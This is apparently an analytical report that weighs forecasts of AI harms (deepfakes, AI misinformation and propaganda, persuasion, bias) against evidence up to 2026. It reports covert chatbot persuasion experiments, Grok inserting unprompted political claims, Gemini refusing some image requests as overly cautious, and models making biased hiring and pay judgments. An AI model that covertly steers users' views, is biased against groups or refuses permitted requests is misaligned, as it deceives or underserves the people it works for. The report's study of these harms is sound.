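The US midterms of November 2026 are too recent to judge firmly, because the voter records and large surveys researchers need usually appear months after an election. One change was visible well before the campaign, when the committee that made the October 2025 deepfake of Schumer was willing to be identified. The fake carried a small label and had him speak words he had given to a reporter in an interview. Forecasters had mostly expected the makers of deepfakes to hide, and methods for tracing or unmasking a fake do little when its maker openly identifies itself.

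### Were the political forecasts wrong, early or prevented?

If the warnings were only early, the effects of deepfakes should have grown as the tools improved. In 2019, one website needed 250 photographs and two days to make a face-swap video, while by 2024 anyone could clone a voice in minutes. Deepfakes did become common in politics, about three years later than the warnings predicted. But there is still no good evidence that they changed election results, despite better tools and dozens of national elections.

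Events would also turn out milder than forecast if the warnings led people to prevent harm, and people did prepare. A memo from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) records meetings on protecting the 2020 election from forgeries, and Hwang lists new rules at Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, contests to build detection software, and a US military research program. Some of these measures clearly fell short. Facebook's 2020 rule covered AI-made video but not audio, and the Slovak fake was audio. In Facebook's contest, the winning detector was right only about 65% of the time on videos unlike those it had trained on.

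Filters on the AI tools themselves are a better candidate. OpenAI said that in the month before the 2024 election ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates. Such a log can be evidence that filters stopped a harm, though many of those users probably wanted a joke. But in August 2024 Grok began making pictures of Trump and Harris with few limits, and users posted them widely on X. No one has found that they affected the election. Sixteen months later, Grok's weak limits on sexual pictures let users make millions of them in days. This is only one comparison, and not an experiment, but it suggests that filters matter much more for sexual abuse than for elections.

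On present evidence, the forecasts mostly overestimated the harm from deepfakes. Voters are hard to persuade by any method, as the experiments on campaign contact found, and liars already had cheaper tools. Hwang judged the scale correctly in 2020, but he wrongly expected the most worrying fakes to come from software built by states, when the notable ones came from cheap commercial tools.

Chesney and Citron's claim that a fake would tip an election "sooner or later" has no date, so no number of elections without such a fake can refute it. It could also come true without anyone knowing, since almost anything can change the result of a close enough race. Weeks before the Northern Ireland election of May 2022, strangers shared an explicit video that supposedly showed Cara Hunter, a candidate, who said it was a fake. She won her seat by 14 votes, but if she had lost by 14, nobody could have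 proved that the video was the cause.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend was the first of the political warnings to come true. Late in 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had not appeared in public for months, and his government released a video of him giving a New Year's address. He looked odd, and opponents called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video. Ajder and colleagues, whose company was consulted on the case, report that forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation and that Bongo had suffered a stroke. The video did harm even though it was apparently genuine, but it was at most one cause of the coup attempt, because the soldiers had other grievances.

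Others have since used the excuse on purpose. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers argued in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded remarks by Musk about the car's self-driving software might be deepfakes, but the judge rejected the argument. In August 2024 Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was AI-made, though thousands of people had been there. A year later, Trump said a video of someone throwing things out of a White House window was AI, and added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

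Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether the excuse works. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, participants read about or watched a politician's real scandal and were then given the politician's claim that it was fake. The claim won back some support when the scandal was presented as text, but mostly failed when there was a video. This counts against the original forecast, which was about people dismissing recordings. However, the experiments ran before realistic AI video was widely available, so people may have since become more willing to doubt what they see.

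Chesney and Citron noticed that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes. Experiments by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow support this. Warning people about political deepfakes before showing them videos did not help them pick out the fakes, but it made them doubt real videos more. Forecasters who repeat the warning widely enough may therefore help cause the harm they predict.

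### Why the visible harm drew less attention

Ajder and colleagues found that nearly all deepfakes were pornographic, but spent three pages on pornography and six on politics and cybersecurity. Bateman also said that political discourse had received most of the attention. Vice, which had broken the story of the Reddit forum, was an exception. It used the 2019 count to stress that people were using deepfakes to harass women, while political use was still to come.

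That difference in timing is probably part of the explanation. Forecasters look for what has not happened yet, and sexual deepfakes already existed. Chesney and Citron acknowledged that others had predicted before them that deepfakes would spread far beyond pornography. Focusing on new harms makes sense when existing ones stay the same size, but sexual deepfakes were about to spread from actresses to schoolgirls. Forecasting that growth would have been at least as useful as forecasting a new harm.

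The choice of harms to forecast may also have depended on who commissioned the work. NATO has a center for studying propaganda, and think tanks write for banks and election officials. In 2019, girls whose classmates might use an app to make fake nude images of them had no comparable sponsor. The people who commissioned forecasts asked about their own problems. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits who paid for the work by Hwang and Bateman.

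Many writers also treated deepfakes as a problem of deception, to be solved by detecting them, labeling them and teaching the public to be skeptical. These remedies do very little for a woman in a fake sex video. Measuring harm by audience size, as the 2018 bet did and the London ranking of AI crimes tended to do, also made her case look minor.

Forecasters in 2018 had a reasonable case for focusing on elections, because a stolen national election would harm millions and even a small chance of one deserved attention. But they rarely weighed that chance against the certain harm of sexual deepfakes. Publicity about these deepfakes also carried risks for women. When a journalist exposed DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images from photographs of women, in June 2019, so many people tried to download it that its servers failed. Its makers withdrew it within days, but copies were already circulating,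 and people were soon selling an "improved" version for a dollar a picture.

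## Forecasts of AI-generated misinformation compared with events

Most warnings about political deepfakes described a single forgery that did great damage. Warnings about language models covered at least three different harms under the word "misinformation": propagandists might flood the internet with cheap false text, AI might persuade people by tailoring arguments to each person, and chatbots might mislead their own users by mistake. False text does harm only if people read and believe it, and persuasion requires people willing to engage with an argument, whereas a chatbot's error could mislead a user who has simply asked a question.

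### What forecasters and skeptics expected

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger and colleagues (2021) at the AI company DeepMind described 21 risks, without dates or probabilities. They distinguished false information that a model gives its users, such as bad medical or legal advice, from deliberate abuse, such as cheaper disinformation or personalized scams. They traced the false information partly to the way developers train the models.

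In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues forecast how language models would affect covert campaigns to sway public opinion, which governments often run. They drew on a workshop held in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. They expected the models to make propaganda cheaper, so that more groups could use it, including firms that sell it as a service. They also expected better-written messages and new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with one person at a time. Two of the six authors worked at OpenAI, which had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared similar abuse.

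Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, thought such fears were overblown. Their argument about volume runs roughly as follows:

1. Producing more misinformation changes what people read only if they want more than they can already find.
2. They can already find plenty, because false stories are free and easy to invent, and most of them go unnoticed.
3. A small, very active group reads most of it. These people seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan.
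4. People's attention doesn't grow when the supply does.

One argument that demand for misinformation matters more than supply is that conspiracy theories are easy to find in every country but more popular in corrupt ones.

Simon and colleagues also doubted that more convincing falsehoods would make much difference, because most people see so few. Suppose someone reads 100 reliable articles a month and two misleading ones. If AI makes reliable articles 1% more appealing, the person might read one more of them. Misleading articles would have to become 50% more appealing to gain one more read. Simon and colleagues estimated that the increase in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger for misleading content than for reliable content to have the same effect.

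On tailored persuasion, they argued that the main expense is reaching people, which generative AI does not reduce. They added that studies of targeted political advertising had found small effects and that language models had no information about their users. They mostly set chatbot errors aside because models were changing too fast to judge and they saw no clear way for the mistakes of well-meaning users to spread far enough to endanger society.

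Like the people they criticized, Simon and colleagues gave no date or probability, and whether the fears were "overblown" depends on which warning one has in mind. Their reasons are easier to check than their conclusion, but they leave a gap. The ratio of 20 to 100 describes the overall balance of what people read, and a false rumor can send a mob to the wrong house without changing that balance.

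### More fakes, and how much harm they could do

The supply of AI-made falsehoods has grown. Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, published four fact checks involving suspected AI content in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025 (*Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, 2025). Its *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

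These figures are a rough guide at best, and Full Fact called the first comparison anecdotal. Its staff choose which claims to check, and they have probably become quicker to suspect AI. Some of the growth may also come from people using image generators to make fakes they would once have made by doctoring photographs by hand.

The forecast was mainly about text, for which there is the least evidence. A fact-checker can often tell that a video is synthetic, but a false article written by a chatbot looks like any other false article. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) cites research that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, but many of those posts are presumably true, or at least harmless.

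Counting fakes doesn't show how much harm they do. Full Fact and the University of Westminster tried to estimate this with a model by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a former journalist who founded the fact-checking organization Africa Check. He developed it from 250 false claims that circulated in Africa. As CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* explains, the model asks three questions:

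1. Would the claim, if believed, leave people with a substantively false understanding?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question?
3. Do those people have the means and the motive to act on it, now or after hearing it repeated?

The number of believers needed to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. One believer can take a fake medicine or attack a stranger, but changing an election result may take thousands. The model therefore accounts for harm from rumors and mobs, which the argument about the overall balance leaves out.

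Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* applies the model to 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered content that people in Britain saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The analysts judged that 46 of them (41.1%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as riots, fraud or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or no such potential. Eighteen of the 112 were only narrowly inaccurate, which the model treats as harmless. Of the remaining 94, which were substantively false, about half had the potential to do specific harm.

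This potential is a forecast, and nobody tracked what the viewers did afterwards. Simon and colleagues would point out that people don't necessarily believe what they view. The standard is also fairly easy to meet, because an item qualifies if it could add to a gradual change in attitudes through repetition. The analysts identified 58 possible outcomes, and 39 of them would affect a large part of society or all of it, for example by shifting political attitudes or climate policy. Researchers would find these outcomes the hardest to trace to one video.

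The 41.1% figure is not a rate for AI fakes in general, because the sample was not exhaustive and fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look important. Showing that AI makes misinformation more harmful would require applying the same model to falsehoods made without AI. In a 2024 trial of the method on 100 claims, researchers from the University of Wisconsin-Madison found that it helped fact-checkers choose what to work on, but that different people struggled to apply it consistently. The trial has one small link to events, in that authorities in France and Britain were investigating the consequences of two of the claims marked as potentially harmful.

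A flood of AI-generated misinformation could also do harm by making people distrust everything. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact, reported in Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), 48% of the British public said political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions, and only 3% found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine. But Simon and colleagues had warned that alarm about AI could reduce trust in accurate news, and the poll can't separate the effect of the fakes from that of the warnings.

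### Propagandists who use ChatGPT

OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned are the best record of how propagandists use language models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), from February, found that propagandists typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described accounts that invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

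OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes people apparently working from Iran who invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict with the United States and write pitches to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The earliest article dates from July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI exposed the campaign.

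The same people also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. The articles, by contrast, could reach an audience that other people had already built. Because the operators, the tool and the broad subject were the same in both cases, the comparison is close to a natural test of the skeptics' argument about attention.

The case also exposes a weakness in the skeptics' reasoning. Simon and colleagues treated the quality of false content and its reach as separate matters, and thought better quality would matter little if few people saw it. Here the quality of the writing helped the content reach readers. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that an Iranian operation would have struggled a lot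 more with this a few years ago. The British site Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Not every placement required much skill. One persona posted on the community pages of the American site Daily Kos, where anybody can publish without review.

A Russian operation in the same report relied much more on people. Its operators set up a fake research center in Latin America and recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and sometimes claimed credit for events they had not caused. Their widest-reaching success was posing as an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A convincing letter would have been enough to do this. A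 Polish news report on one event led a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections* that people should worry more about humans than about AI systems, and this operation supports their argument.

Goldstein and colleagues predicted the form of AI propaganda fairly well. Propaganda became easier to produce and better written, and OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a contractor. But OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Nobody measured whether the articles changed readers' minds. OpenAI can report only on the accounts it catches, so a group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in its reports. The company also has an interest in showing that it finds such campaigns before they do much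 damage.

### Persuasion in an experiment and in ordinary use

Simon and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had proved that generative AI could make content more persuasive by personalizing it. By 2026, researchers had shown that AI is very persuasive, though not because of personalization. In the first experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with either an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

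The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for hours and earned bonuses for changing minds. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

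The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when an AI or a person was making things up. The forecasters were right that AI would persuade, but this evidence suggests it doesn't need to tailor its arguments. Other research that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla cite suggests that AI microtargeting has modest effects.

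Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that recent models outperform standard campaign advertisements. Such advertisements usually achieve little, so a model can outperform them and still have little effect.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

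These experiments also skip the step that the skeptics considered hardest, getting people to have the conversation, because the researchers paid them to do so. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

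The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive measure that combines three questions, the covert effect was small but statistically significant, at 0.034 standard deviations compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

Lack of opportunity explains only part of this tenfold gap. The topic rarely came up, even though the researchers had chosen it because it touches on jobs and money, and 40% of the participants with the covert chatbot never saw it mentioned. That was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction worked only through those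 conversations, the effect on the people it reached was about

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations. That is double the average effect but still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how little the chatbot could say without giving itself away. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the finding that persuasion depends on the number of claims. Some of the gap also comes from the covert effect fading before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among participants who'd had a suitable opening in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was about three times the overall average.

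Even at this low dose, participants rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that instructed its chatbot to argue harder would risk losing customers. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people quickly noticed.

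A determined company might still get a larger effect than Velez and colleagues did by training the model to persuade, instead of just instructing it, or by having it draw on slanted sources. But most voters hold firmer views on abortion or immigration than on basic income, so a covert chatbot would probably move them less on those two issues. Velez and colleagues add that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

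### When the chatbot is simply wrong

The false answers that Weidinger and colleagues warned about can occur without anyone trying to mislead people. According to Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination, models are especially likely to get rarely mentioned facts wrong. Practical details about voting in one county are rarely mentioned, and they also change from one election to the next.

Chatbots also repeat other people's falsehoods. In August, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and more than one replied with misinformation, in some cases even after Full Fact had published a correction.

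The skeptics' strongest argument, that misinformation mostly reaches people who go looking for it, doesn't apply to a voter who asks a chatbot when the polls close and wants the right answer. The harm also doesn't depend on the mistake spreading. In the terms of Cunliffe-Jones's model, it is enough for one person to believe the wrong answer and act on it, because that person may lose a vote. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire was intended to have the same result.

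It is unknown how many people, if any, have lost votes this way. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, or 5,100 in every million. If one in ten of those were about logistics and one in ten of the answers was wrong, about 50 conversations in every million would give a wrong answer. Both fractions are guesses, and some people would check elsewhere. Errors this rare would be hard for journalists to notice, but they could still matter in a very close local race.

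### Which forecast did best

The table shows how each forecast scored on the four questions. The entries on size are the least certain because none of the early forecasters gave a number.

| Forecast | Named in advance? | Form and victims right? | Size and timing right? | Action in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of cheap false text | Yes | Partly: the fakes that people identify are largely images, audio and video, and some propagandists did better by placing articles in existing outlets | Supply grew; no measured effect on beliefs to match | Partly: OpenAI banned accounts, in one case after about 15 months |
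| Tailored persuasion | Yes | Partly: AI persuades, but apparently through the number of claims it makes | Large in paid conversations, small in ordinary use | Unclear |
| Chatbot errors | Yes | Yes | Several chatbots still gave misinformation in August 2026; harm not measured | Unclear |

The forecast of chatbot errors was the most accurate, probably because it required the least guessing about what propagandists or voters would do. But Weidinger and colleagues did not say how often errors would occur or how many people would act on them.

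The skeptics were right that people's limited attention would restrict the reach of AI-generated misinformation. The Iranian comments that drew so few views are good evidence for this, as are the participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment who never heard the argument. Account bans are a poor alternative explanation, since propagandists could have switched to open-weight models, and the record contains no evidence that a flood of content from those models swayed anyone. The skeptics were too confident that persuasion is difficult, since it proved fairly easy once a conversation had started, although its effects were mostly temporary. They also limited their claims to rich democracies with strong news media. Nearly all the later measurements come from Britain and the United States, so the effects in the Latin American countries that the Russian operation targeted remain largely unmeasured.

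Their argument about reach also depended on false content having to compete for attention with everything else on the internet. False content in a chatbot's answers doesn't have to, because users come to the chatbot and read what it writes. If people begin to ask chatbots about politics as often as they now ask about work, covert persuasion and ordinary mistakes will reach many more of them, and the results from 2026 will be a poor guide to the effects.

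## Forecasts of biased output compared with measurements

Bias takes even less guesswork to forecast than chatbot errors. A researcher can learn whether a model treats two groups differently by asking it a few thousand questions, whereas someone forecasting propaganda has to know who will write it and who will believe it. Other researchers can repeat the test on later models, so bias has the longest run of comparable measurements of the three harms. By 2024, those measurements showed that many models had begun to favor the groups that people had expected them to disadvantage, a result missing from the early warnings.

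### Three sources of bias and the first tests

In their 1996 article *Bias in Computer Systems*, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted biases by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society and enters a system through its designers or its data. Technical bias comes from the way the system works. Their main example was airline reservation software that ranked some carriers' flights below others and showed only a few flights per screen, so travel agents seldom saw the lower-ranked ones. Emergent bias appears only when people use a system for a purpose or population its designers did not have in mind.

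All three kinds of bias apply to generative AI. Training on internet text in which most doctors are men gives a model a pre-existing bias, and a filter that removes a dialect from the training text adds a technical one. Emergent bias could appear when an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to score job applicants. A developer who tests the chatbot only in ordinary conversation won't find this bias.

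OpenAI tested GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, for pre-existing bias in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. Researchers gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of a male and a female word coming next. A male word was more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. The average logarithm of the female probability divided by the male one was −1.11, which means, if the logarithm is natural, that a male word was typically about three times as likely. When the openings included "competent", as in "The competent detective was a", the average was −2.14, which makes a male word about 8.5 times as likely. Using "incompetent" instead gave almost the same average as the original openings.

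The researchers also had seven sizes of the model write hundreds of short texts about racial and religious groups. In five of the seven, the words near "Black" were more negative than the words near the name of any other racial group. GPT-3 used "terrorism" more often in texts about Islam than in texts about other religions. These prompts asked the model to talk about race or religion, so the results don't show how often these associations would appear in ordinary use.

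Two years later OpenAI published a list of risks with DALL·E 2, its image generator. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reports that the company admitted the system "inherits various biases from its training data". A request for a "CEO" produced only men who looked white, and a request for a "nurse" or "personal assistant" produced women. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that 23 outside researchers had looked for flaws before the release, and that OpenAI followed their advice to give only a few hundred people access at first.

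OpenAI had therefore named the harm and its likely victims before most people could use either system, but it was describing models it had already built. The forecast was that the bias would last and hurt people. An essay from Chatham House, a British think tank, made this forecast explicitly, predicting that AI's known flaws would carry over into generative AI and "whatever AI breakthroughs come next". It also predicted that a model that learns from a male-dominated industry would tend to pick men.

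### How a test works

Economists developed the method for testing employers. In a famous experiment from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out invented résumés and found that white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. To test a language model the same way, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Write a résumé that suits a real job advertisement.
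2. Copy it, changing only a marker of the group, usually the name.
3. Give each copy to the model separately, with the same instruction, and record the answer.
4. Repeat this for thousands of jobs and many names, since any one pair can differ by accident.
5. Compare the rates at which the model accepts each group.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with about 6,000 American job postings and four pairs of invented candidates for each, which made 24,024 pairs. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Pairs in which both candidates got the same answer don't affect the gap. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the white-sounding candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding one in 443, so the gap was

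$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

If names made no difference, those 1,396 pairs should have divided about evenly, and a split this lopsided would almost never happen by chance.

Auditors of real hiring systems usually report an impact ratio instead:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{the group's selection rate}}{\text{the highest selection rate of any group}}$$

Suppose 6,000 white people and 4,000 Black people apply to a company, and its software passes 1,800 of the white applicants (30%) and 900 of the Black applicants (22.5%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 22.5 / 30 = 0.75. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough threshold, below which they suspect discrimination. At the white rate, 1,200 Black applicants would have passed, a difference of 300 people. If the software instead passed 90% of white applicants and 82.5% of Black applicants,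 the ratio would rise to 0.92, above that threshold, but the difference would still be 300 people.

Real applicants differ in experience, so a ratio of 0.75 doesn't prove that the software responds to race. A matched test can prove that, but it can't show how many of a company's actual applicants are disadvantaged.

### Hiring tests from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models in this way, seven of which are in the table. A positive gap means white-sounding or male names did better, and a negative gap means Black-sounding or female names did. The impact ratios are for whichever group did worse and are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

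| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Impact ratio | Gender gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 0.98 | +1.92 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (may be chance) | 0.99 | −5.80 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | 0.99 | −1.85 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 0.93 | −0.84 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | 0.98 | −2.12 | 0.96 |
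| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (may be chance) | 1.00 | +0.11 (may be chance) | 1.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 0.98 | −0.67 | 0.99 |

GPT-3.5 was the only one of the 14 models to favor white-sounding names or men by a significant margin. Gao and colleagues point out that its race gap was larger than the 1.6-point gap economists found among large American employers. That comparison makes the model look worse than it was, because it accepted 91% of candidates, while employers call back only a small share. The impact ratio in the 2004 experiment was about 0.67, while only one ratio in the table is below 0.8, and in that case men were at a disadvantage.

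GPT-3.5 is outdated, and so is the simple forecast that a model will repeat the prejudice of past employers when it sees a name. The newer results are less settled because most of the gaps are small, the models are mostly cheaper versions rather than the strongest ones, and the latest dates from April 2026. Other tests show that changing the task can also reverse the result.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) reviews conflicting findings on bias in hiring. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. These models favored white-sounding names in 85% of comparisons and female names in only 11%. In another study, models that wrote hiring emails favored white over Hispanic applicants, though acceptance rates shifted with the wording of the prompt. A GPT model that scored about 361,000 résumés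 in 2025 gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones, a pattern that a test of race alone or gender alone could miss.

Other tests mostly found preferences for women and minorities. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment that turned each real application into eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. The models generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarizes two larger comparisons. David Rozado tested 22 models across 70 professions, and nearly all the models preferred women. In the other comparison, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

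*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, yet recommended lower pay for her, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar they recommended for him. Keita and colleagues found a smaller pay gap in the same direction when they had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%.

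Part of that gap came from wording, since the male versions described the candidate with words like "decisive" and the female ones with words like "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues used identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Developers may have trained their models against biased hiring decisions and paid less attention to salaries, though these experiments can't show whether that is the reason. An auditor who tested only the hiring decision would conclude that the models favor women, and one who tested only pay would conclude that they favor men.

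### Prejudice against a dialect

The way someone writes can be a marker of race, as a name can. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested language models on African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar. For example, "I be so happy" can describe something that happens habitually. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English, and a second set in which the tweets in the two dialects did not match in meaning. They inserted each tweet into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and measured which adjectives were likely to follow according to the model.

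The models linked the dialect with words such as "lazy" and "stupid" and with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted speakers of the dialect 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty for speakers of the dialect 27.7% of the time and for speakers of standard English 22.8% of the time.

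Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The adjectives that the models chose when asked openly about African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05 on a favorability scale from −2 to 2, but the adjectives they linked to African American English did not improve significantly. A developer who looked only at the answers to direct questions would have thought the bias was nearly gone.

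Those models have also been replaced, but the prejudice persists in newer ones. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5, using both names and dialect. All 19 rated people with Black-sounding names as more hireable than people with white-sounding names, by 3 percentage points on average. All 19 also rated writers of African American English as less hireable, by about 30 points, for texts with the same content.

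The dialect figure rests on only 15 pairs of short introductions. An employer might reasonably want standard English in a letter to a client, but that wouldn't explain why 16 of the models also judged the writers to be less intelligent. Hofmann and colleagues had already tested other dialects and texts full of errors, and concluded that a general dislike of nonstandard writing could not explain their results.

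*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) suggests a technical cause. The filters developers use to clean training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. The automatic graders used in post-training also tend to score standard English higher. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, this adds a technical bias to a pre-existing one. A forecaster who knew only that the internet contains racism would not have predicted the technical bias.

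### Pictures, and a correction that went wrong

Tests of image generators in 2023 mostly confirmed OpenAI's warning. In one comparison, DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion all under-represented marginalized groups. Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that images generated from prompts for occupations exaggerated existing gender and racial disparities, and that asking explicitly for the opposite of a stereotype helped only a little.

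Newer results on gender are mixed, while those on race have changed little. *BAFIS* (2026) compared generated pictures of workers with German labor statistics and found that the models did not exaggerate gender differences, though every model was biased toward white faces. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) had two commercial generators each make 1,600 pictures from prompts such as "a person" and "someone". A face-analysis program classified 96% of the people as white. It classified no one as Black in the pictures from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and 38 people as Black in those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Such programs make mistakes, but separate skin-tone measurements also showed mostly light skin.

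Google's image generator drew women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 71% of the time. OpenAI's results also depended on the exact wording, with "a human being" giving 99% men and "someone" giving 73% women. A forecaster who expected image generators to treat men as the default person would have been right about OpenAI's but wrong about Google's.

Developers' attempts to correct these biases have caused other problems. Vox reported that DALL·E 2 drew fewer women overall after OpenAI filtered sexual pictures out of its training data. In July 2022 OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender. In OpenAI's own tests, users became 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. Users who requested a person holding a sign sometimes found "black" or "female"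 written on it, which suggested that OpenAI was adding such words to their prompts. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) found that DALL·E leaned toward women and noticed it changing their prompts.

The best-known mistake of this kind came in February 2024 from Google's Gemini, which Google had tuned to show a range of people. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. Gemini also drew America's founding fathers as people of color and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people about three weeks after introducing the feature, and began restoring the feature that August. The company explained that its tuning had not allowed for cases where a range of people was clearly wrong, and that the model had become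 far too cautious.

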